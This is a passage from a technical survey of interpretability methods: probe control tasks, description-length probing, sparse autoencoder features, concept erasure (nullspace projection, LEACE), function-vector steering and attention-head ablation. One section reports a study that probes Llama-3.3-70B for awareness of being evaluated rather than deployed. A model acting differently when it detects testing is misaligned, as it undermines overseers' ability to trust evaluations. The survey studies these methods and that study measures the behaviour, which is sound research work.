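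Researchers use control tasks for many properties besides grammar and must redesign the control for each one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gave every activation at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. A second control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this second control by an average of 0.284 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting something besides position.

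Shuffling the labels is the most common control today, but it tests less than Hewitt and Liang's version. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes to track whether a running count was odd or even. Probes trained on the true labels were almost perfect, while those trained on shuffled labels stayed at 50%. Shuffled labels follow no rule, so even the most powerful probe will do no better than chance on new examples. The control can detect information leaking from the training set into the test set, or labels that can be predicted from position alone, but not a probe that computes the answer itself.

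### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both how accurately a probe extracts a property and how much effort the extraction takes. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is close to zero when the probe is confident and correct.

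Bob also needs the probe. In the simpler of their two methods, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next batch, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. With $n$ labels drawn from $K$ classes and batches ending at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total cost is

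$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $x$ are the activations, $y$ the labels and $\theta_i$ the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. If the activations have a clear structure, the probe learns it from a few examples and the later batches are cheap. If it has to memorise, every batch stays expensive.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with a larger MLP. On ELMo's first layer, the probe's accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, but the real tags took 96 kilobits to send and the random ones 515. On the input layer below it, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), yet the real tags still took fewer bits (173 kilobits against 302).

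Barez and colleagues recommend using description length to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity. At a minimum, they say, researchers should report a control task, use the simplest probe that works, show the trend over layers as well as the peak, and check that the result holds for different random seeds and data splits.

### Controls in a study of evaluation awareness

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues combined several controls in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (July 2025), which looked for signs that Llama-3.3-70B can tell a test from real use. They trained a probe on each of six datasets at each of the model's 80 layers, 480 in total.

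Nguyen and colleagues averaged the activations for each of two classes and used the difference between the averages as the probe's direction, rather than fitting a logistic regression. They scored a new prompt by measuring how far the activation at each token lay along this direction and taking the mean. One of the six datasets was very simple and consisted of "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was aware of being evaluated. The best probe from this dataset, at layer 23, separated test prompts from deployment prompts in an existing benchmark with an AUC of 0.816.

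They compared this probe with three baselines on the same benchmark.

| Classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Probe at layer 23 | 0.816 |
| Number of special characters in the prompt | 0.598 |
| Length of the prompt | 0.584 |
| Random directions at the same layer | 0.517 |

For the last row, they drew random directions from a normal distribution with the same statistics as the trained probe. This checks whether just any direction of a similar size would have worked, and it clearly would not. The comparison slightly favours the trained probe, because they picked its layer using its score on the same benchmark they reported. Taking the best random direction over all 80 layers would be fairer, though it is unlikely to close the gap of 0.3.

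It is less clear what the probe detects. Nguyen and colleagues found that prompts classified as tests tended to be more structured, and that real user questions about maths were sometimes misclassified because they looked like benchmark problems. The probe may respond to the style of a benchmark even when the model does not treat the prompt as a test. Length and special characters are crude measures of style, so a classifier trained on the full text of the prompts would have been a stronger baseline.

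### When many layers tie for best

If scores are nearly equal over many layers, the location of the peak is mostly chance, but researchers often summarise a layer profile by its peak and say that the property is "at" that layer. In Di Cicco's profile of layers 29 to 36, the average score ranges from 0.873 to 0.878. When he selected the best layer separately for each of the 50 splits, using only the training data, the choice varied between splits.

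| Layer | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times chosen | 13 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Layer 30 ranks first, but another layer scored higher in 34 of the 50 splits. Di Cicco says it can't be distinguished statistically from its neighbours, though he also interprets the slight decline after it as a sign that the last layers shift to predicting the next token. A difference of 0.005 is too small to support that interpretation.

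Layers tie most often when the task is easy. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports an AUC of about 1 at every depth of two small models when the examples differed only in a few words. On more varied examples, the best layer depended on the model and the property, and in five of eight cases it was the first or second layer. With 100 test prompts, 99% and 100% accuracy differ by one prompt, which is too little to rank layers. A harder dataset or a comparison of description lengths may separate them. In Voita and Titov's experiment, ELMo's two upper layers were almost tied on accuracy (97.5% and 97.3%), but sending the tags took 96 kilobits from one layer and 115 from the other.

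We would also expect plateaus from the structure of a transformer. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so information written at layer 10 is still there at layer 20 unless something has overwritten or obscured it. The layer where the score first rises is therefore a better clue to where the information appears than the layer where the score peaks. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) uses profiles this way, ordering the carries and digits of a sum by the layer at which a linear probe comes close to 100%. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates* reports the first layer to reach 60% and the share of layers that do. Di Cicco saved only the last eight of 36 layers, so his profile can't show where the signal begins.

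Choosing the best layer by its test score also inflates the reported result. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured this effect by choosing among 12 layers on separate data instead, and found that choosing by test score added 0.001 to 0.019 to accuracy. That increase is too small to matter for a claim that the information is readable, but it is larger than the differences between layers in a profile as flat as Di Cicco's.

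### Ready-made markers from sparse autoencoders

A probe needs labelled examples of a property that the researcher has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder is a way to get candidate markers without labels. It is a second network, trained on the activations of the first. In its simplest form, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

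where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first step turns the activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$, and the second rebuilds an approximation $\hat h$ from that list. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises nonzero entries in $z$, so only a few entries are active for any input. Each entry is called a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction.

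If neurons respond to unrelated properties because of superposition, each of these features may come closer to responding to a single property. A language model can write a short description of a feature from the texts that activate it, and a researcher can then search these descriptions for a marker. Reading the features doesn't affect the original model, but inserting the imperfect reconstruction into it does.

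In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes work better on sparse autoencoder features than on raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page, and took activations at the last token in Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and an MLP.

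To make the comparison fair, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best validation score for each task, once with the feature-based probes among the options and once without. The feature-based probes scored best in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. On average, they didn't help when training data was reduced or one class was made rare, and they did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

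Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for feature-based probes. Kantamneni and colleagues think weak baselines may explain it. When both the feature-based probes and the baseline used only last-token activations, the feature-based probes outperformed the baseline on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when they used the maximum of each feature over all tokens and the baseline still used only the last token. When the baseline could also use all tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%.

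Feature descriptions can also be misleading. A feature labelled as names of researchers and scientific authors identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989. A feature that responds mainly to punctuation separated human from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop. Another feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. It detects the English phrase, but a researcher who tested it only in English could have thought it detected the concept.

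These tasks mostly concern properties of a text, so the results are weak evidence about whether features help locate a skill such as addition. Features did better in one case, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from a quarter of its labels. On those sentences, a single feature that responds to ungrammatical text matched the vote considerably more often than a logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. The logistic regression could still help find the errors, since most of the sentences it classified as ungrammatical, despite being labelled grammatical, really were ungrammatical.

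## Testing whether the model uses what a probe reads

The usual way to find out whether a model uses what a probe reads is to remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the model gets worse at its task. If $w$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces each activation $h$ at the layer with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

and lets the rest of the network run on $h'$. The dot product measures how far $h$ lies along $w$, so the new activation has nothing left along $w$ and the old probe gives the same output for every input. If the model's accuracy falls sharply, researchers usually conclude that it relied on the property. If accuracy barely moves, they conclude that it didn't.

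Both conclusions assume that the removal deleted the property from the layer. *Refit the Probe*, by Yuhang Jiang, uses a two-number activation to show how this assumption can fail. Suppose a property $y$ is either 0 or 1 and the network writes it twice, so the activation is $h = (y, y)$. A probe may learn to read only the first number, which makes its direction $(1, 0)$. Removing that direction gives $h' = (0, y)$. The old probe is now useless, but a new one can read $y$ perfectly from the second number.

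If a model holds two copies of $y$ and only the first is removed, the effect on accuracy depends on which copy the later layers read. If they read the first, accuracy collapses even though $y$ is still present in the second. Accuracy stays the same if they read the second, even when the model depends on $y$ completely. A collapse therefore shows that the model reads the removed copy, but unchanged accuracy doesn't show whether it uses $y$.

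### The refit check

To check whether the property has been removed, the researcher trains a new probe on the altered activations. If the new probe is as accurate as the old one was, the property is still there.

Jiang ran this check on small networks trained on three tasks, each of which requires an updated answer after every token.

- In Parity, the network reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
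- In S₃, each token rearranges three objects, and the network reports which of the six possible arrangements they are now in.
- In Dyck-2, the tokens are two kinds of bracket, and the network reports how many brackets are open, up to ten.

Jiang trained five network designs on each task, from four random starting points each, which gave 60 networks. The designs were a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention) and two older recurrent networks. All the networks had four layers and between 0.4 and 0.8 million parameters.

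In 58 of the 60 cases, a probe refitted after one direction was removed came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. Accuracy stayed at 1.000 for the transformer's first layer on Dyck-2 and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for Mamba's last layer on Parity. Both exceptions were Mamba networks trained on Parity, and only one of them lost much accuracy. Refitted probes also recovered when Jiang removed all $K-1$ independent directions of a probe that distinguishes $K$ classes at once.

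The effect on the networks' own answers varied with the task, as the two-copy example would predict. On Dyck-2, removing the probe's direction cost the transformer close to a third of its accuracy, even though the number of open brackets was still perfectly readable. On Parity and S₃, it cost between 0% and 4.9%. (An appendix gives drops of 19% and 32% for Mamba and the transformer on Parity, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

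A small drop can also come from how the researcher fitted the probe. Researchers often rescale activations so that every number in the vector has the same spread. Converting the probe's direction back to the original scale then puts extra weight on numbers that hardly vary, so removing that direction barely changes the activation. In a larger, pretrained Mamba tested on Parity, activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%, which doesn't show whether the model uses parity.

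Ties between layers can also make the results misleading. On Dyck-2, probes were perfect at several layers of the four-layer Mamba, and the layer selected as best was the third in two networks and the fourth in the other two. Removing the direction reduced performance by 12% to 14% at the third layer but did not reduce it at the fourth. Averaging the four results would have suggested that the networks differed, although the difference came only from the choice of layer.

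### Removing every direction a probe can find

If a property survives one removal, the researcher can continue until no probe finds it. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection.

1. Train a linear probe on the activations.
2. Project the probe's directions out of the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until the new probe does no better than always guessing the most common class.

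In the two-copy example this takes two rounds. The researcher then runs the model with all the collected directions removed and measures the damage.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used the procedure to test which grammatical properties BERT relies on. BERT is an older language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. The researchers erased one property at a time from the activations that feed BERT's word-prediction step, then measured how often it still predicted the right word. Removing many directions harms predictions regardless of what those directions encode, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions as a control. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy was 94%.

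| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
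| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use in the layer tested. The probes did about 25 points better than always guessing the most common class, yet erasing the boundaries didn't hurt word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use them in earlier layers. BERT does use part of speech, since erasing it did far more harm than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because erasing them removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much harm.

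In these tests BERT could see the word it was predicting, which is why its accuracy started so high. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's original training, accuracy started at about 57% and two of the results changed. Erasing grammatical relations now lowered accuracy to 4.7%, the same as erasing random directions. Erasing the starts of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random directions, and erasing the ends lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4, so BERT may use them slightly after all.

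Erasing a property also erases whatever correlates with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels as an extra input and retrained the output step. They call this check selectivity, but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name. For the 45 part-of-speech tags, accuracy recovered from 12.3% to 92.7%, so most of the damage came from losing the tags themselves. For grammatical relations it recovered only to 73.8%, so the erasure had also removed other useful information. The check slightly overstates the recovery, because adding the labels and retraining raises accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing has been erased.

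### What erasure cost the sequence models

Jiang applied nullspace projection to the four-layer networks and to two pretrained models, Mamba-130M and a transformer called Pythia-160M, after fine-tuning them on the same tasks. The paper measures damage as a relative drop:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after erasure}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

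A value of 1 means the model's performance has fallen to chance. Erasure stopped after at most 256 directions, a third of the width of these models, even if a probe could still read the property. The figures below are averages over four fine-tuning runs.

| Task and model | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Relative drop, probe directions | Relative drop, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
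| Parity, Pythia-160M | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Dyck-2, Pythia-160M | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Dyck-2, Mamba-130M | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

On Parity, the test reverses the earlier conclusion. Removing a single direction had reduced Pythia's relative accuracy by at most 3.6% and Mamba's by almost nothing, while erasure reduced Pythia's by 71% and Mamba's by 89%. The Dyck-2 results are weaker evidence because removing 256 random directions already did serious damage, especially to Pythia.

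The Parity result proves that the near-zero drops from single directions were false negatives, but it doesn't show that the model uses parity in any further computation. The erasure took place at or near the end of the network (in the last three of Pythia's 12 layers and the last two of Mamba's 24), and after the final layer only a normalisation step and a linear output step remain. Fine-tuning had trained that output step to report parity, which makes it a linear probe for parity, so removing everything that linear probes can read there is almost certain to ruin the answer. The same limitation applies to most of the four-layer results on Parity and S₃, where the drop was between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of task and design.

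Dyck-2 gives better evidence that the network uses the information internally, because a probe could read the number of open brackets much earlier. In the four-layer transformer, removing 32 directions from the first layer, with three layers of computation still to follow, caused a relative drop of 0.83, compared with 0.04 for 32 random directions.

In a four-layer Mamba trained on Parity, erasing only 23 directions at the last layer was enough to bring a fresh probe close to chance (0.514, where chance is 0.5), yet the network lost no accuracy. This result is hard to explain. The normalisation step is nonlinear and might have made parity readable again, but the paper doesn't test this.

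The results also vary widely between runs. Pythia's drop of 0.71 on Parity has a standard deviation of 0.35. In the pretrained models, only 4 of 16 erasures brought the probe down to chance, so complete erasure might have caused larger drops. The largest model in any removal test was Pythia-410M, which Jiang tested only on Dyck-2 and without nullspace projection. Its probe was most accurate at layer 22, but removing a single probe direction reduced performance most at layer 9. In Mamba-130M, removing the direction from the best layer for probing caused a drop of 0.7%, while removing the direction from four layers earlier caused a drop of 46%. All of these models had been trained or fine-tuned to output the property that the probes read, so the tests don't show how erasure would work on a skill that a large language model learned in ordinary training.

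### Erasure in a single step

Nullspace projection removes many directions because each round deletes whatever the latest probe used. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that removes the information available to linear probes in one step. The formula makes the average activation the same for every class, which a theorem shows is necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear classifier from achieving a lower training loss than a constant guess.

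Equal averages are enough because training losses such as the one in logistic regression are convex, which means that the loss at an average prediction is never higher than the average of the losses. A linear classifier therefore does no better on the real activations than it would if every activation were replaced by the average for its class. If those averages are identical, the activations don't help it predict the class.

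For a property with two classes, only one direction separates their average activations. In the two-copy example, the average activation is $(0, 0)$ when $y$ is 0 and $(1, 1)$ when $y$ is 1, so the direction to remove is $(1, 1)$. Removing it turns $(y, y)$ into $(0, 0)$, which clears both copies. The probe's direction, $(1, 0)$, predicts $y$, but removing it leaves the second copy in place. This qualifies the finding of *Refit the Probe*, because removing a single direction can be enough to block linear probes if the researcher chooses it correctly. By the theorem, Parity needs only one direction removed, whereas nullspace projection used up to 256. Dyck-2 has 11 classes, so it needs at most ten.

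Many transformations would make the averages equal. *LEACE* picks the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \bar h)$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. The matrix $W$ whitens the activations, which means it rescales and rotates them so that all directions have the same variance and no two are correlated. $P$ keeps only the part that varies with the property, and $W^{+}$ converts that part back to the original scale. The formula then subtracts it from $h$.

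The guarantee does not mean that all information about the property is gone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that when two classes have equal averages, the ranking of examples, which AUC measures, can still carry information about the class. Suppose that along some direction every example of class A has the value 0, while examples of class B have the values 1, 1, 1 and −3 equally often. Both averages are 0, so a logistic regression learns nothing from this direction. But an example from class B ranks above one from class A three times out of four, which gives an AUC of 0.75. If the classes are equally common, a cutoff at 0.5 would classify seven out of eight examples correctly.

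An MLP neuron can apply such a cutoff, so the next layer may make the property linearly readable again. A model that keeps its accuracy after LEACE may therefore still be using the property. Nullspace projection often removes far more of the activation and leaves less to recover, but it also does more unrelated damage. *LEACE* proposes concept scrubbing, which applies the erasure to every layer's output before the next layer reads it. This is a stronger test of whether the model depends on the property at all, but a drop in accuracy doesn't show which layer depended on it.

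LEACE can also remove too much. If the property correlates with the answer to the task, erasing it removes some of the information the model needs to answer, whether or not the model used the property. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a variant that also prevents linear classifiers from detecting the property but preserves the covariance between the activations and the task's labels.

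### Reading one tensor and altering another

All of these tests need the probe and the removal to act on the same tensor, the array of activations at one point in the network. Software libraries make it easy to use different tensors by mistake, and the code raises no error when this happens. *Refit the Probe* defines the target as the residual stream immediately after a given layer and before any final normalisation, and describes two architectures whose code returns a different tensor.

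A Mamba layer returns two tensors, its own output and the residual stream before that output is added. The stream after the layer is their sum. A researcher who saves only the second tensor gets the activations from one layer earlier. The error was 0.31 of the true activation's length in the middle of the network and over 0.90 at either end.

In GPT-NeoX, the architecture of the Pythia models, only the last saved tensor causes a problem. The standard option for saving activations returns the residual stream before each layer, then one more tensor taken after the final normalisation. A probe trained on that last tensor reads normalised activations, while an intervention on the last layer changes unnormalised ones, so a direction the probe finds doesn't correspond to the same direction in the activations being changed.

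Jiang reports being misled by the Mamba version of this error in an earlier analysis, where no layer of the pretrained Mamba appeared sensitive to removing a direction. When the probe and the removal were applied to the same tensor, the sensitive layer described above appeared, with its 46% drop. Jiang also withdraws a comparison at Pythia's last layer, which would have to be redone to correct it. Using the same code to capture and alter activations avoids the error. For Mamba, that code calculates the layer output needed to make the sum equal the intended value.

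### Vectors that steer without a readable answer

The tests described so far start with information that can be read from the model and check whether the model uses it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports cases of the reverse, where a vector changes a model's behaviour even though a standard readout does not detect the answer.

The vectors are function vectors, which make a model perform a task without being given examples of it. To build one for naming capitals, Nadaf ran the model on 15 prompts that contained worked examples and 15 that didn't. The function vector is the difference between the average activations at the last token:

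$$v_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{with examples}} - \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{without}}, \qquad h_\ell' = h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

The second equation adds the vector to a new prompt's activation at layer $\ell$, with a strength $\alpha$ that the researcher chooses.

The readout is the logit lens. A transformer predicts the next token by normalising the final activation and multiplying it by a matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same two steps to an activation from an earlier layer, as though the network ended there. Unlike a probe, it needs no training. Nadaf counted a success if the first token of the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

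The experiment covered 12 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, plurals and capitals, on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A task counted as steerable if the function vector gave at least about 10% accuracy, and as decodable if the logit lens passed the same threshold at any layer. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were both, ten were only steerable, three were only decodable, and one was neither. In the most striking case, a vector added at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B produced the right capital for 88% of countries, while the logit lens did not exceed 5.6% at any of the 32 layers.

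Those two figures aren't directly comparable. The 88% is from the best of eight prompt wordings, which averaged 67%. More importantly, the logit lens figure comes from runs without the function vector, in which the model named the right capital only 8% of the time. When the model isn't about to give the right answer, that answer may not be there for the logit lens to read.

Nadaf also applied the logit lens to the steered runs, which is the fairer comparison, and it still scored only 7.8% on this task. But at the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own prediction of the next token. A low score there means the expected token was rarely among the model's ten most likely, even though the model went on to name the capital. The model must usually have written something else first or started the name with a different token. Some of the gap therefore comes from scoring, because steering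 counted as successful if the right answer appeared anywhere in the first five tokens, while the logit lens was scored on only one.

The scoring is even looser for naming a word's first letter, the task in three of the ten cases. An output passed if it contained the letter anywhere, so a model could have passed by repeating the word.

Trained decoders narrowed the gap further. Correcting each layer's scale and offset before applying the logit lens made little difference, but an MLP probe, checked against a control task with shuffled answers, found the answer in five of the ten cases. Nadaf describes the other five as invisible to every decoder tried. Three of them involve the colours of objects. There are so few possible colours that the control probe scored at least as well as the real one on all six models, so the check would have missed colour information even if it were there. In one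 model, the logit lens alone found the right colour 73% of the time. In a fourth case, which involves synonyms, the probe was tested on words it had never seen in training. The same kind of probe scored zero on past tenses in a model where the logit lens scored 100%, so its failure on synonyms is weak evidence that the information is absent.

The paper's own figures also contradict Nadaf's claim that steering matches or beats the logit lens for every task on every model. The logit lens scored 100% and steering 92% for translation into Spanish on one Mistral model, and the three decodable but unsteerable cases are also counterexamples.

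The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that function vectors don't contain the answers they produce. When Nadaf applied the logit lens to the vectors, on average at most 3.5% of the 50 highest-scoring tokens were correct outputs for the task, even though some of the vectors steered the model with over 90% accuracy. This makes sense because a vector for naming capitals has to work for every country, so it can't contain "Paris". It more plausibly encodes the instruction to name a capital, which later layers carry out.

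A linear probe should be able to read that instruction easily. A function vector is the difference between two average activations, and the theorem behind LEACE implies that a linear probe can tell two sets of activations apart whenever their averages differ. A probe trained to distinguish prompts with examples from prompts without them should therefore succeed at the layer where a probe for the answer fails. To find where a model handles capitals, a researcher would need to probe for the task as well as the answer. Steering alone wouldn't show where this happens, because an added vector can work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

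## Switching components off to find the ones a capability needs

Erasure tests whether a model uses one property at one layer, but a skill such as addition depends on many properties, and the researcher may not know what they are. Ablating a whole component, usually an attention head, doesn't require a list of them. Bair and colleagues define the effect of a head $h$ on a task $T$ as

$$\Delta_h T = \mathrm{Acc}_T(M) - \mathrm{Acc}_T(M \setminus \{h\})$$

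where the first term is the accuracy of the intact model $M$ and the second is its accuracy without the head. If a model gets 80% of sums right with the head and 50% without it, the effect is 30 points.

### Choosing a replacement value

To switch off an attention head, the researcher replaces its output with something else. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over many prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on another, random prompt.

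Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. Their models judge whether a statement is true or false, and each statement has a partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. Suppose a neuron has activation $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$. Replacing the activation with a value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

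At a dose of 1, the neuron keeps its normal value. At 0, it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1, it takes its value for the other statement in the pair. For a neuron with activation 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, the doses would work as follows:

| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 0 | 0 |
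| Resampled from a similar true statement | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| Resampled from a similar false statement | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | 2 |

In this example, only setting the neuron to its mean value removes the signal. Zero lies beyond the neuron's usual value for false statements, so zeroing the neuron pushes the model towards "false" on both prompts and could even improve its answer on the false one. Resampling sometimes changes nothing, so researchers average over several random prompts.

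Bair and colleagues used zero ablation throughout and checked it against mean ablation for the maths heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing five heads lowered the score on the GSM8K maths problems by 40.6 points, and replacing them with their means lowered it by 36.3. The choice made little difference here, but in Han and colleagues' experiment on Qwen neurons, one replacement value did five times as much damage as another.

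### Finding heads without testing each one

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. A greedy search for the five that matter most to a capability would switch off each head in turn, keep off the one whose loss does the most damage, and repeat with the rest until five were off. That takes about 5,120 evaluations of the model. Bair and colleagues needed far fewer because they switched off many heads at once and worked out the individual effects afterwards.

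For example, a researcher might ablate two heads at a time in a four-head model that scores 80 when intact.

| Heads ablated | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 50 | −30 |
| 2 and 3 | 40 | −40 |
| 3 and 4 | 70 | −10 |
| 1 and 4 | 80 | 0 |

Assume that the effects add up, and write $x_i$ for the change in score from ablating head $i$. The four runs then give $x_1 + x_2 = -30$, $x_2 + x_3 = -40$, $x_3 + x_4 = -10$ and $x_1 + x_4 = 0$. These equations don't have a unique solution, because for any number $t$ they are satisfied by

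$$x = (t,\; -30 - t,\; -10 + t,\; -t)$$

Setting $t = 10$ gives effects of 10, −40, 0 and −10, which would mean that three heads matter. Setting $t = 0$ gives 0, −30, −10 and 0, which would mean that two heads matter, the fewest for any value of $t$. A researcher who has reason to think that few heads matter should therefore choose $t = 0$.

With a thousand heads, nobody can compare all the solutions by hand. Bair and colleagues use the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the effects:

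$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \frac{1}{2n}\,\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

Here $y$ holds the scores from $n$ runs, $\beta_0$ is the baseline, and $\Phi$ is a table of ones and zeros recording which heads were off in each run. The $\lambda$ in this formula sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the dose. In the four-head example, the sum of absolute values is $40 + 2|t|$ for $t$ between −30 and 10, so the penalty favours $t = 0$, which is the sparsest solution.

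The idea comes from compressed sensing, a signal-processing technique that reconstructs a signal from few measurements when most of the signal's entries are zero. For the GSM8K search on Llama-3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues used 100 runs, each with about 2% of the heads (about 20) switched off, so each head was off in about two runs. They scored every run on the same 100 questions and tested the selected heads on the full dataset.

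### Five heads for mathematics

The intact Llama-3.1-8B answered 78.5% of GSM8K correctly. Zeroing the five highest-ranked heads lowered this by 40.6 points on average over several searches, and lowered the average of four general benchmarks by 1.0 point. Zeroing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by 6.0 points, with wide variation between draws.

Switching off the same five heads lowered the score on Arithmetic, a set of bare sums, by 60.2 points, although the search had used only word problems. Switching off heads found with Arithmetic lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2 points. This is good evidence that the heads help with calculation rather than with the style of one dataset, at least in this model. In Llama-3.2-1B, switching off the heads found with GSM8K lowered the score on that dataset by 22.8 points but the Arithmetic score by only about 2, so the smaller model can do bare sums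 without whatever those heads contribute to word problems.

Most of the damage in the 8B model comes from two heads, L16H21 (head 21 in layer 16) and L15H13. Ablating only these two lowers the GSM8K score by about 35 points. Nikankin and colleagues had already described both in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, using a different method. L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in a sum and L15H13 to the second. The agreement between the two methods makes the result more credible, though the compressed-sensing search did not find L2H2, a third head that Nikankin and colleagues had identified.

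These roles also help explain why the heads aren't enough on their own. A head that fetches a number supplies an input for addition, but something else may do the adding. Removing the heads that fetch the numbers would ruin the sum even if the components that add them were intact. The layers also fit Yan's copying experiments, in which everything needed for the answer had reached the last token by layer 17 of the closely related Llama-3-8B.

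Swearing was the most concentrated skill Bair and colleagues studied. Ablating a single head, L11H2, cut the number of swear words Llama-3.1-8B produced on 12 prompts by 82%, and all four search methods they compared ranked this head first. But the count would fall just as far if the model started refusing or censoring its answers. An ablation shows that a score depends on a head, but researchers must read the outputs to find out what changed.

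### Universal heads and format heads

Bair and colleagues filter out the universal heads, which many skills depend on, before reporting results for a skill. This partly explains the small losses on general tasks. In the Llama models, these heads are all in the first two layers. Without one of them, L1H29, Llama-3.1-8B scores almost nothing on maths and code and loses 37.9 points on general benchmarks. It repeats one sentence of its reasoning on maths problems, and on one set of programming tasks it writes the same prime-testing function whatever the question.

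The heads labelled "universal" don't matter equally for every capability. Removing L1H29 has almost no effect on swearing or rhyming, and removing L0H31 lowers the score by 68.3 points on one programming benchmark and by 2.6 on Arithmetic. L0H31 attends almost entirely to the marker that opens the text. Many models direct spare attention to that position, and Bair and colleagues suggest the head may help set up this pattern.

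Two smaller models have heads tied to a test format. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating L0H14 lowers the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, from 60.4% to 23.7% (guessing would give 25%). It has the same effect on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but lowers the GSM8K score by only 1.3 points. A researcher trying to locate dangerous biology knowledge could easily have picked this head, because removing it causes a convincing drop in the WMDP score, even though the knowledge probably remains in the model.

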